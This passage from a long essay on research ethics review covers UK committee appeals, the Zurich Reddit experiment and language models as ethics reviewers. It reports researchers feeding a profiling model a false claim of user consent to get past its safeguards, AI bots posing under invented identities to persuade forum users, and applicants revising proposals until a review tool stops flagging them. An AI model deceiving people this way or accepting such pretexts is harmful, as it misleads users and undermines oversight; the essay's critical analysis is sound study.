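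A UK study normally goes to one committee, so a trial like this would have about a one in four chance of refusal, depending on which committee staff sent it to. A refused researcher can appeal, and a second committee then reviews the same application. Under the Common Rule, a refused researcher can respond only to the board that refused her.

If the second committee were drawn at random from the other 11, it would approve the trial 9 times out of 11 (82%). If every refusal were appealed, about 95% of such trials would end up approved. England's seven appeals in 2023–24 fit this pattern, though the numbers are tiny. Second committees approved four studies and refused one. The HRA advised the other two applicants to submit new applications because their studies, which had started in proportionate review, needed so many changes.

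Appeals can correct a committee that is too strict but not one that is too lenient, because no researcher appeals against an approval. Appeals against an AI system's decisions have the same limit. A claimant who loses a benefit has a reason to complain, but a patient who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot may not know that anything is wrong. An organization that wants to find both kinds of mistake also has to review some approvals a second time.

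None of the three exercises compared proportionate review with a full meeting. The HRA is unusually well placed to do so because it could send the same application to ten sub-committees and ten full committees and see which problems only the full committees found. The results would be much better evidence about light review than its turnaround time.

The HRA has moved away from comparing committees. The comparison exercises took up time in busy meetings, suitable applications were hard to find, and reports arrived late. In late 2023 it tried an online survey, in which 207 individual members gave their views on paying young people to take part in research. That was about 67 more than usually joined an exercise, and the results came back much faster. But the survey aimed to build consensus on an issue, and a survey of individuals can't show whether two committees would treat the same study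 alike.

Neither the Health Research Authority's audits nor its satisfaction scores show how many dangerous studies the committees stopped, how many they let through, or whether faster reviews missed more. The *HRA and Devolved Administrations Accreditation Scheme Report* (2026) covers 21 committees audited between April and September. Five received full accreditation, six accreditation with conditions and ten provisional accreditation. The auditors looked at membership, training, minutes and whether committees had followed procedure, for instance by having a quorum. Of the people who gave the HRA feedback in 2025, 84% rated it at least 7 out of 10, but a researcher may well be satisfied with a quick approval that overlooked a risk.

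### Urgent AI cases

The fast-track scheme is still a useful model for AI oversight because it shows an organization can set the depth and speed of a review separately. Suppose that at two in the morning, hospital software recommends moving a patient out of intensive care to free a bed. During the day, three clinicians review such recommendations. At night, the hospital could let the doctor on duty approve them alone, which is faster because the review is less thorough. Or it could keep three clinicians on call to join a video meeting within 20 minutes and ask the same questions they would ask during the day.

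The second option takes more staff time. With 12 clinicians on the rota, each would be on call one night in four and might get no calls on most nights. The Health Research Authority replaced its own standby arrangement, a separate fast-track committee, with places at ordinary committees' meetings, partly to make the service sustainable. The fast-track committee took applications five days before a meeting and gave feedback two or three days after it. Applicants now submit seven days ahead and wait about five days for feedback, but they have more meetings to choose from. A hospital with several panels could likewise reserve the first place at each meeting for urgent cases, and keep people on call only for cases that can't wait until the next meeting.

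Some decisions can't wait even 20 minutes. For these, a panel can decide in advance what the software may do without approval, preferably actions a doctor can reverse. The panel can review the cases the next day.

The hospital would also have to decide who may call a case urgent. If the ward that wants the bed can decide, it will probably use the label often, and the clinicians on call will be too busy for the real emergencies. The HRA mostly avoids this problem by fast-tracking listed types of trial, without asking each applicant to prove urgency. But its list favours trials that could go to other countries, so a company can get a quick review of a drug that nobody urgently needs. A hospital should base its list on how much a delay would harm the patient.

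## The Zurich experiment on Reddit: AI research after ethics review

In April 2024, the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a plan to use AI chatbots in online forums. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forums' rules, but this advice was not legally binding. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted about 1,700 AI-written comments on a debating forum without telling anyone there that AI had written them, which the forum's rules prohibited.

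### What the researchers did

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes her mind, even partly, she awards it a "delta", so the researchers could measure persuasion by counting deltas.

According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of the study, software assigned each suitable post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every condition, the system drafted 16 replies, ran a knockout tournament with an AI judge, and posted the winner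 after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that received AI comments, because the researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, argues that these exclusions could explain the whole effect if the AI did worse on the discarded posts. That seems too strong. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 comments earned deltas, so even if the AI had failed on every discarded post, its success rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. His stronger objection is that the comparison doesn't account for effort or truth, since the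 AI could write at length and invent a life story to suit each argument.

According to the forum's moderators, AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said that one of their team had reviewed every comment for harm, but Munger quotes their plan, which allowed this review "before or shortly after" publication. A person could therefore correct the system, but didn't always have to approve a comment before users saw it. The reviewers also belonged to the team that wanted the results.

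The researchers told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to the instructions reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The users had done neither. Munger thinks the researchers wrote this to get around the model's safeguards. The model had no way to check the claim and accepted it, much as Coast's board accepted that the FDA had cleared the gel.

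### Advice that the researchers could ignore

The researchers told the moderators that the university's IRB had approved the study, and gave an approval number. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university said that such opinions are recommendations and that the researchers are responsible for the project.

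Both accounts could be accurate if the committee gave the project a number and attached advice to it. But the researchers could not have followed the advice about platform rules and still run the study on this forum, because the moderators banned undisclosed AI comments and later said they would have refused permission. The researchers nevertheless treated the outcome of the review as approval. A binding opinion could have required the moderators' written agreement before the study began.

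Swiss universities often review this kind of research themselves. The University of Lucerne's *Ethics Board* lists research in social networks among the projects that can fall outside the jurisdiction of the cantonal ethics committees, the official regional boards. An advisory committee can still have influence if the university refuses to fund or host projects that ignore its advice. Even that might not have worked in Zurich. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's statement that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards. The university concluded that it wasn't responsible for the project, yet the researchers were citing its approval the following spring. An approval should end, or pass to a new institution's committee, when the person who holds it leaves.

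### The change after the review

In *META*, the post that told users about the experiment, the CMV Mod Team (2025) says that the committee had authorized "values based arguments". The researchers then switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the committee. They had mentioned a provision that lets a group of studies go through review before the details of each are settled. The Reddit study was one of four in its application, and the only one with AI bots.

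Personalizing the comments meant adding only five facts about each user to the prompt, but it was a large change for the users, because a stranger's software was now reading their old posts to infer their ethnicity and politics. Personalized comments did only about as well as generic ones, and the model trained on previously successful comments did worse. The committee couldn't have known these results in advance, but it could have asked why the study needed people's personal details.

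The researchers had another good opportunity to return to the committee. They told users that 21 of their original 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid those accounts' posts from other people. They continued with the remaining 13. A board that had approved a hospital trial would expect to hear if the hospital had stopped the trial's staff from entering most of its wards.

### The researchers' defence, and the consent nobody gave

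The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Earlier experiments had often paid volunteers in artificial settings, while a hostile group running bots would not ask for permission. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes them as saying that "an unaware setting was necessary" and that the committee had acknowledged prior consent was impractical. They considered 10 to 15 posts a day a negligible disruption to a forum that gets 7,000. In a comment quoted in ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit*, they said that anyone could already use these models for worse purposes, such as manipulating elections.

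The moderators replied that the study showed nothing new. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. Their reply doesn't fully answer the defence, because old posts can't show whether a live user will change her mind after reading a comment she believes a person wrote.

Another weakness of the defence is that, although warning each user would have spoiled the measurement, asking the moderators would not have. The moderators had helped with other studies, and one told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The moderators would have refused this study, but a refusal does not make consent impractical. The researchers could also have recruited users who agreed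 to receive some undisclosed AI comments over the next six months. Those users would have been a little suspicious at first, but the test would still have been much closer to real life than one with paid volunteers.

Ethicists disagreed with the researchers about how much the social value of the results could excuse. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the Washington Post that high social value can justify deception, but that researchers should involve the communities they study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says participants must be told about even low risks.

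People also disagree about how low the risks were. The university told the moderators that they were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Neither cited a survey of the people who had received the comments. Users of the forum can no longer be confident that they are talking to people, a harm that counting posts understates. Someone whose view changed in November because of an invented story about rape might not have learned that it was invented until the moderators' post on 26 April.

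### A warning, a legal threat and no paper

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, apologize publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee had no legal authority to block publication, and the university thought doing so would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights".

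The response sped up once the public knew about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands and banned the accounts. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported on 29 April that the researchers had decided not to publish. They later apologized. The committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

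Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling, but had not yet opened a formal investigation because she first had to establish whether the university or individuals had done the research. Although the paper was withheld, other researchers are still working with the comments more than a year later. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses how the accounts used invented identities to gain authority in arguments.

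### AI research that boards barely see

An ethics committee did review the Zurich study. The researchers interacted with living people and recorded their responses, which would also count as human subjects research under the Common Rule if the rule applied to the project. But much AI research uses only existing data, and most of it requires little or no review under the rules.

SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on protecting people in research, calls much AI research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). For example, a team might train a model on medical records. Doctors collected the records to treat patients, so the collection isn't research, and the team's later use of them is often exempt. If it isn't exempt, it will probably count as minimal risk, go to expedited review,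 and very likely qualify for a waiver of consent. Most boards would also take the rule against weighing long-range effects to mean that they can't consider harm to groups, such as a model that reinforces an existing bias.

If the Zurich researchers had only profiled users, guessing their ethnicity and politics from public posts without posting any comments, a US institution might well have called the study exempt because the posts were publicly available. Yet many of those users had never chosen to disclose this information. SACHRP asks whether research that recreates private facts this way differs meaningfully from research on identifiable records.

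SACHRP would extend oversight to some data collection done only to train or test an algorithm. Some people argue that this isn't research. SACHRP agrees if the algorithm will only ever be used on the original data, but otherwise wants it treated like a new diagnostic test. Many of the harms reach far beyond one institution, and SACHRP thinks the federal government is better placed to deal with them than a patchwork of local boards.

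The UK is also trying to clarify which projects count as research, partly to reduce unnecessary reviews. The HRA's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research*, revised in May 2026, promises a new version of the online tool that tells developers whether their AI project is research. By 2028 the HRA also intends to improve training for committee members and set out what it expects when researchers use AI to write protocols or support consent. A clearer boundary will save developers time, but a hospital can harm patients with an AI system whether or not it calls the project research. Somebody else therefore has to review the projects that don't count as research, and the plan offers their developers only information about other regulation.

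The plan's measures of success include 20% fewer people reporting duplication and at least 80% satisfaction among volunteers. Neither measures whether committees have become better at finding problems in AI studies. The HRA could test that by sending committees an invented application with a known flaw, such as training data from only one hospital, before and after the training.

### Reviewers who can't assess the system

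Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 15 members and 10 administrators from ten health research ethics committees in Tanzania. Only one of the 15 members worked in information technology. The committees' procedures covered research in general but not AI, and most training focused on conventional ethics and clinical trials. One administrator said staff could check that forms were complete, but "evaluating algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our capacity".

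Committees brought in outside experts, who were often hard to schedule. Money was also short, and one member said some protocols waited two or three months for review. Monitoring after approval was the weakest part. An administrator described it as "nearly impossible" with the available staff and funds.

These are interviewees' accounts of their own difficulties, from interviews that ended in June 2024. Haule and colleagues didn't test how many problems the committees missed. Lack of money and staff would hamper any kind of review, but the shortage of AI expertise probably isn't unique to Tanzania, since the HRA plans training for its own members.

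Haule and colleagues conclude that a single approval before a study starts is not enough, because AI systems change through retraining and new data. Some systems do, but many stay the same until somebody installs a new version or edits the prompt. A committee can require that person to notify it first, which takes much less work than monitoring a system continuously. The committee mainly needs to define which changes must be reported.

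### Which changes should reopen review

Nobody could maintain an AI system if every edit counted as an amendment, because committees can take weeks to review an amendment and a team may adjust a chatbot's prompt every few days. But if the team alone decides which changes are important, it can make an important change without review, as the Zurich researchers did. A committee can avoid both problems by listing in its approval letter the kinds of change that need review.

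The size of the change in the software is a poor guide, as the five extra facts in Zurich showed. A better question is whether the committee's reasons for approving the system still hold. For a chatbot that talks to patients, the list might look like this:

| Change | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A new colour scheme | The team logs it |
| Prompt | An instruction to give shorter answers | The team repeats an agreed test, and one reviewer looks at any answer whose meaning changed |
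| Model | The supplier replaces the underlying model | The team repeats the test; one reviewer can approve a pass, and the full committee considers a failure |
| Personal data | The chatbot starts to read medical records | Full committee |
| Purpose or users | It starts to encourage people to join, or to talk to teenagers | Full committee |
| Human checks | A nurse who read every conversation now reads one in ten | Full committee |
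| Urgent repair | Staff block a topic after a dangerous answer | The team acts at once and reports it afterwards |

The last row follows the Common Rule's exception for immediate hazards and should cover only changes that restrict the system. Otherwise, a team could call any new feature urgent.

The committee still depends on the team to report honestly, because it can't watch the team all the time. The system should therefore record the model version and exact prompt with every conversation, so that an auditor can compare them with the ones the committee approved without having to understand how the model works.

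### A consent chatbot gets a new model

Suppose a hospital is testing an asthma drug. A chatbot explains the trial to patients and answers their questions, and a nurse then takes their written consent. Before approving this process, the ethics committee had the researchers test the chatbot on 200 questions. Forty of these concerned patients' rights and safety, such as whether someone can leave the trial. The chatbot answered 190 correctly, and all ten mistakes concerned practical matters such as parking.

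A year later the supplier retires the model and offers a newer one. The chatbot's name, screen and prompt stay the same, so patients wouldn't notice the change. The researchers repeat the test, and the new model gives 196 correct answers. But two of its four mistakes are about patients' rights. It tells one imaginary patient that she will lose her place at the asthma clinic if she leaves the trial, which could frighten a real patient into staying.

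If review reopened only when accuracy fell, the hospital would install this model, because accuracy rose from 95% to 98%. But the committee had set a separate pass mark of 40 out of 40 for questions about rights and safety, and the model missed it, so the case goes to a full meeting. The members require the chatbot to answer those questions with wording they have approved. The researchers make the change, and the new model passes.

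Even with 40 correct answers out of 40, the error rate could be as high as about 7%. If 300 patients each asked one such question, around 20 could get a wrong answer. The researchers would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, and the questions should vary as real patients' questions do. The committee can add a simpler safeguard by having the nurse ask all patients, before they sign, what would happen if they left the trial.

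The test can also miss a change in how persuasive the chatbot is. Suppose 60 of the last 120 patients to use the old model joined the trial, compared with 78 of the first 120 to use the new one. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The new model may explain the trial better, or it may be pushing people to join with answers that are each true. If patients join more often but understand the trial no better than before, somebody should read the conversations. The committee could require the researchers to report both comprehension and enrollment after the first 100 or so patients.

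If the supplier had switched models without telling anyone, the log would show which patients had talked to the new one. The nurse could then call them, correct what the chatbot had told them about leaving, and ask whether they still wanted to take part.

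## Language models as ethics reviewers

The committee in the asthma trial reviewed a language model, but a committee could also use one to read protocols and point out possible problems to the members who decide. Nickel made an early case for this in 2024, suggesting that AI could highlight the relevant parts of a protocol and find precedents, and that committees should help design such tools instead of adopting whatever becomes available. The World Health Organization (WHO) takes a similar view in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026).

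The main motive for using language models in ethics review is a shortage of time and staff. Joel Seah, who co-wrote the Chat-IRB proposal, says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) that some US boards have a one-person office. Large boards are expensive. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman et al., 2026) reports that one leading US academic centre spent around $4.5 million on its IRB in 2024.

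### How Chat-IRB would work

Chat-IRB is the most detailed plan for such a tool, though it is still only a design. A board would start by collecting its past protocols, consent forms, decision letters, questions to researchers and minutes, along with its policies, the relevant laws and published work on research ethics. Staff would have to check all this for bias and confidential details. The board would then choose an existing language model to build on. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that a smaller, open model can run on the institution's own servers, which gives the board more control over sensitive files.

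The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a specialized set of texts. Chat-IRB would be fine-tuned twice, first on general material about research ethics and then on the board's own policies and decisions. The second round is supposed to teach it how this board reasons and writes.

Fine-tuning is a clumsy way to keep up with changing rules, so the design adds retrieval. Software searches a library of current rules and summaries of past decisions, and passes the relevant ones to the model along with the question. When a policy changes, staff replace one document instead of retraining the model. For example, when the insulin chatbot comes up for review, retrieval could find the past decision about the blood-pressure chatbot.

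Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe four uses for the finished tool:

- It screens new applications for missing information and possible ethical problems, and proposes a track: exempt, expedited or full board.
- It writes a preliminary report that summarizes the study, cites precedents and guidelines, and gives a tentative view of the risks and benefits.
- It compares the board's proposed decision with earlier ones and flags differences the board may need to justify. It can also check whether the protocol matches the version the funder approved and the description in the consent form.
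- It answers members' questions during deliberation by finding precedents, guidelines or research.

People would still make the difficult judgement calls and the final decisions. But screening includes proposing a review track, which is more than clerical work. If busy staff accept the model's proposal that a study is exempt, no committee member might read the study, and the proposal in effect becomes the final decision. A board could avoid this by letting the model move a study to a stricter track but never to a lighter one.

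The plan for checking the tool is also weak because it compares the tool's advice only with human decisions. The board would compare it with past decisions before using the tool. Afterwards, auditors would compare it with the board's final decisions and use the differences to train the tool further. The tool could do very well on both tests by copying the board's mistakes. And once members see its advice before they decide, agreement can rise either because the tool has improved or because members have stopped questioning it. To tell which has happened, the board would have to keep deciding some cases without the tool.

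### EthicAlly, a tool for applicants

Boards would also save time if researchers sent them better applications. Steph Grohmann, who heads the ethics committee of the Austrian research organization Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, built a prototype for this purpose and described it in *EthicAlly* (2025). Austrian law doesn't regulate ethics review in the social sciences, so some researchers there have no committee to ask.

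A researcher enters her field, country and proposal on a web page. Within about a minute, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, returns a report with a list of problems, suggested fixes and a risk score from 1 to 5. The tool does not review clinical research, and each report includes a warning that it doesn't replace human review. Grohmann rejects any automation of the committee's own work.

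To test EthicAlly, Grohmann had another model, ChatGPT-4o, write 25 fictional proposals, each with a particular ethical problem. Some of the problems were serious, such as disguised conversion therapy, and Grohmann told ChatGPT to hide these as if it were deceiving a committee. EthicAlly found the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals. It missed the problem in a scheme to give homeless people incentives to take jobs, which it rated as harmless but Grohmann considered an attempt to make them conform. Grohmann admits that many human reviewers would have done the same.

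A score of 24 out of 25 is impressive, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The same person also chose the problems and judged the answers, and nobody counted false alarms. In one proposal, a surgeon planned to interview patients on his own ward. The tool correctly noted that they might not feel free to refuse, gave the study the worst possible score and called it "unapprovable". It suggested having somebody else recruit and interview the patients, a change that a committee could have requested rather than rejecting the study.

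### What the tests found

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2024), two researchers in Bahrain gave four language models seven case studies and asked them to answer questions as IRB members. Each model identified several ethical issues in every case. According to WHO, the models did well on informed consent but worse on whether a placebo was suitable, what risks participants faced and how to reduce them.

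Human boards showed a similar pattern in the recorded meetings, rarely overlooking consent but often failing to weigh risks against benefits. A tool with the same pattern would mostly repeat checks that members already make. In a blog post about the study, *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (2024), Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan say that multiple prompts improved the answers on placebos and risks. But a reviewer who knows to ask whether the placebo is suitable has already thought of the problem.

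The pair also gave ten IRB scenarios to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard. According to a summary by Hosseini and colleagues, the tools recognized conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and none could reliably handle quorum rules. Nobody assessed the quality of the answers.

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) compares how people and models reviewed a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. Two trained ethicists each reviewed the proposal independently, as did the free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five times each. The table shows how many reports raised each of 11 issues.

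| Issue | Ethicists (2) | GPT-4o (5) | Claude (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bias in the data | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in choosing subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The platforms' own rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
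| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is human subjects research at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every model report included the three issues on which both ethicists agreed. This is weaker evidence because the instructions to both people and models suggested privacy, vulnerable populations and scientific validity as categories to consider. The ethicists' lists overlapped little. One raised five issues and the other ten, so either alone would have missed something the other thought important.

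The models missed only a few issues, but those omissions matter for an IRB. None of the ten model reports addressed whether the project counted as research on human subjects, which is one of the first things a board has to settle. Only two mentioned the platforms' rules, a central issue in the Zurich case. Neither ethicist raised data security, though they may have considered the proposal's promise of secure storage sufficient. Only model reports discussed how to share the findings responsibly, and one of them mentioned conflicts of interest.

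Both models raised between six and nine issues per report and averaged 7.6. Hey and colleagues suspect that this narrow range reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal itself. They didn't include a harmless proposal, so we can't tell whether the models would have raised as many issues about one. If the models did this for every study, a board would soon stop reading their concerns.

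Applications for animal research go to a separate committee from the institutional review board. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh had models from OpenAI and Google check these applications for common errors, and human experts then reviewed every application. Hosseini and colleagues report that, on average, at least 80% of the models' flags were correct. The models had trouble with tables, including those that classify drugs and animals' pain.

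Precision doesn't measure what a tool misses. Suppose 100 applications contain 200 errors, and the tool raises 100 flags, of which 80 are correct. Its precision is 80%, but it has missed 120 errors. That is fine if people still check everything as carefully as they did before, but much less so if they assume an application with no flags has no errors.

All of these tests used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. In related work, *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) also used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to extract information such as study design and risks from Japanese research documents. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, October 2026) still used GPT-4, and only to check consent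 forms for one purpose. Nobody seems to have published a test of a 2026 model on the full range of questions an IRB must answer. A current model would probably miss less than the older ones did, so the 2024 results are a poor reason to conclude that AI can't assess risk.

### Who already uses these tools

There is little evidence about how review boards use language models in practice. In November 2025, Seah told Kusterbeck that boards were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews. By July 2026, WHO considered it likely that some committees or members were using commercial chatbots. Both could be right if individual members paste protocols into a chatbot without their board's knowledge. No board seems to have published results from using such a tool in its regular work.

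Some institutions are preparing for boards to use AI. Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* include guides to recruiting and training an AI specialist, who could advise a board on whether, when and how to use AI for sorting and screening. Seah expects commercial boards to adopt AI first because they have the money to build tools quickly. They also have more to gain from speed, as Coast's advertising showed. Zhao (2025) reports in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* that critics' worries include commercial boards' priorities.

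Researchers have adopted AI faster than the boards have. The chair of one US hospital system's IRB told Kusterbeck that members had begun to recognize protocols written with AI because they didn't follow the usual format. The board now asks applicants whether they used it. Existing AI tools for writing applications may not be much help. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary review of 42 such tools, in which only four had any training specific to IRBs and only five could correctly describe what an IRB does, what it reviews and what a consent form needs.

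### Four objections

Hosseini and colleagues, who include staff from the IRB company Advarra, accept that AI can help with review but want strict limits on it. They worry first that a model summarizing the literature on a drug may rely on abstracts, cite studies that don't exist or play down a risk. Readers can catch such mistakes in a published paper, but applications and boards' decisions usually stay private, so an error may remain hidden until somebody gets hurt.

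Ellen Roche's death at Johns Hopkins has been used as an example of the harm a poor literature review can do. The case also supports using language models, because a model that searched widely might have found the 1950s reports that the researcher missed. A sensible rule would let a model suggest sources but require a person to open them. Without such a rule, a model makes an old problem worse. At Hopkins, the researcher and the board each relied on the other, and now both could rely on the same model's summary.

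Confidentiality is easier to deal with. An application may name a small town or tribal community that the published paper will leave out to protect the participants, and pasting the application into a commercial chatbot could expose them. Running a model on the university's own servers reduces this risk, but paying for the computers and the people to maintain them could use up the savings.

The third objection is that reviewers will lose their skills. If a model always supplies a summary and a list of concerns, members get less practice at finding problems themselves, and new members may never learn. Porsdam Mann and colleagues share this worry. Hey and colleagues are less concerned about researchers, because they think researchers do so little ethical reflection now that there isn't much to lose. That argument doesn't apply to committee members, whose job is to reflect. No study has measured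 whether using a tool weakens ethics reviewers' skills. Better models won't remove the risk, because a model that rarely makes mistakes gives its users even less practice at catching them.

A researcher may write her application with a model from the same company that supplies the board's tool. Hosseini and colleagues fear an echo chamber in which the tool rates the application too favorably. Hey's results suggest how this could happen. All five GPT-4o reports mentioned bias in choosing subjects, while all five Claude reports left it out. A single GPT-4o run would have caught the omission, which a sixth Claude run would probably have repeated.

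Suppose a model misses one serious problem in five. If the researcher and the board use different models whose mistakes are unrelated, both models will miss only one serious problem in 25. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, both will still miss one in five. In practice, the benefit of using different models would be smaller, because models from different companies share some training material and presumably miss some of the same problems.

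Cheating also becomes easier when researchers and the board use the same model. Grohmann quotes Nickel's warning that researchers might learn to avoid "language that triggers a flag". EthicAlly detected the disguised proposals in its test, but their author had no chance to read its report and try again. A real researcher could revise her proposal until the warnings stopped, and she would then know that a board using the same tool would find nothing.

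### Quorum and votes

Hosseini and colleagues want federal rules to state that AI can't vote or count toward a quorum. They know of no board that has tried allowing either. The Common Rule refers to members' immediate families, which plainly implies that members are people, but an explicit ban would settle the matter. If a model could be a member of the smallest lawful board, then at a meeting with a bare quorum, the model and one person could outvote the only other person present.

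There are better arguments for the ban than theirs, which is that counting a model would imply that it is a sentient person. A member who votes for a dangerous study has to explain her vote afterwards, which a model can't meaningfully do. Whoever writes the model's instructions could also influence the vote without attending the meeting. And if hundreds of boards gave a seat to the same model, they would all share its mistakes.

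Barring a model from voting would do little harm even if models became better than most members at spotting problems, because a nonvoter's good objection can still persuade members. A board could treat a serious warning from the model like a member's written question, which holds up the decision until somebody answers it. It is harder to prevent members from deferring to the model too much. If they always follow its advice, the model effectively decides the outcome, so the board should record how often members disagree with it and why.

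### When deference might be reasonable

Seah doubts that disagreement is always a good sign. Boards typically include clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people, but many have no ethicist. Seah notes in his conference slides that the law doesn't explicitly require one. He told SPIRIT that a short, one-off training course is unlikely to make anyone an expert in ethical analysis. He asks whether such a board might be justified in deferring to some degree to a model that had proved accurate and reliable.

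Board members already defer to one another, like the reviewer who relied on the board's oncologist, and this is not considered a failure of judgement. The problem with Seah's suggestion is that "accurate" has no clear meaning for questions without an agreed answer. A board can check whether a model correctly spotted a missing phone number, but not whether it correctly judged how much pain a piece of knowledge is worth. Deferring to a tested tool is reasonable for questions the board can check. For ethical questions with no agreed answer, a board without an ethicist could invite one to advise it, as the Common Rule allows, whom its members could then question.

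Members could try to judge the model by the reasoning it displays, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope will make models easier to check. But Grohmann cites research showing that the displayed steps don't always match how the model reached its answer. Seah also warns against relying too much on these steps and adds that members need some expertise to evaluate them.

The disagreement is sharpest about poorer countries. *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (Seah et al., 2026) argues that a model could guarantee a minimum standard of review where committees lack people, while also training members. WHO considers over-reliance a particular risk in these countries because members first need to build their own skills. Which argument is right probably depends on what the model would replace. A mediocre tool may be much better than no review or a three-month wait, but worse than training an existing committee.

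### Before, during or after

Hosseini and colleagues suggest using AI after people have finished their review, to look for issues they overlooked. Most of Chat-IRB's uses come before that point. The timing affects how much time the tool saves and how much of the review people still do themselves.

| When the model reports | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before people read the protocol | Saves the most time; researchers can fix gaps early | Reviewers deal with the model's list and stop looking |
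| During the discussion | Answers factual questions before the vote | Whoever asks the question can steer the answer, and others may defer to it |
| After people have recorded a decision | Reviewers' first judgement is their own | Takes extra time; reviewers may defend what they already decided |

A reviewer who reads a consent form before seeing the model's list is more likely to notice wording such as "your care assistant", which one form used for a chatbot. She can then check the list for anything she overlooked.

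Reviewers who read a protocol before seeing the model's warnings may not usually catch more flaws than those who see the warnings first. For example, if 100 protocols each had one serious flaw, a reviewer alone might catch 70 of the flaws and the model alone 80. If the model goes first, the reviewer accepts its 80 correct warnings but looks less carefully for other flaws and finds only six of the remaining 20, so together they catch 86. If the reviewer goes first, she catches 70 and the model finds 24 of the 30 she missed, so together they catch 94 if she accepts all 24 corrections. If she is reluctant to change her mind and accepts only half, they catch 82, fewer than with the model first.

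The choice therefore depends on how much a model's list narrows a reviewer's search and on how often reviewers change a decision they have already made. Nobody has measured either in ethics review, and researchers have mostly studied automation bias in other fields.

Using the model during the discussion is hard to compare with these two because the results depend so much on what members ask. At Coast, a model with access to the FDA's database could have exposed the false claim about the gel before the vote. But a member who favours a study can ask the model for reasons to approve it and read them out as if they were neutral. The board should record every question and answer in the minutes.

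Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to split the model's work into stages. It can check for missing documents before anyone reads the file, since that requires little ethical judgement, and look up facts during the meeting. Members can read its assessments of risks, consent and fairness after writing down their own. The model can prepare these assessments in advance, as long as nobody opens them early, so the only added delay is the time needed to read and discuss them. Seah rightly points out that such delays are justified when the model identifies a real concern that the board had overlooked.

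### A trial to settle the order

A trial could start with individual reviewers, who are easier to recruit than whole boards. Researchers would write 12 protocols with a serious hidden flaw and 12 sound ones. Each of 100 experienced reviewers would read all 24 under four conditions, with three flawed and three sound protocols in each:

- no model
- the model's report first
- a model that answers questions while the reviewer reads
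- the model's report only after the reviewer has recorded a decision
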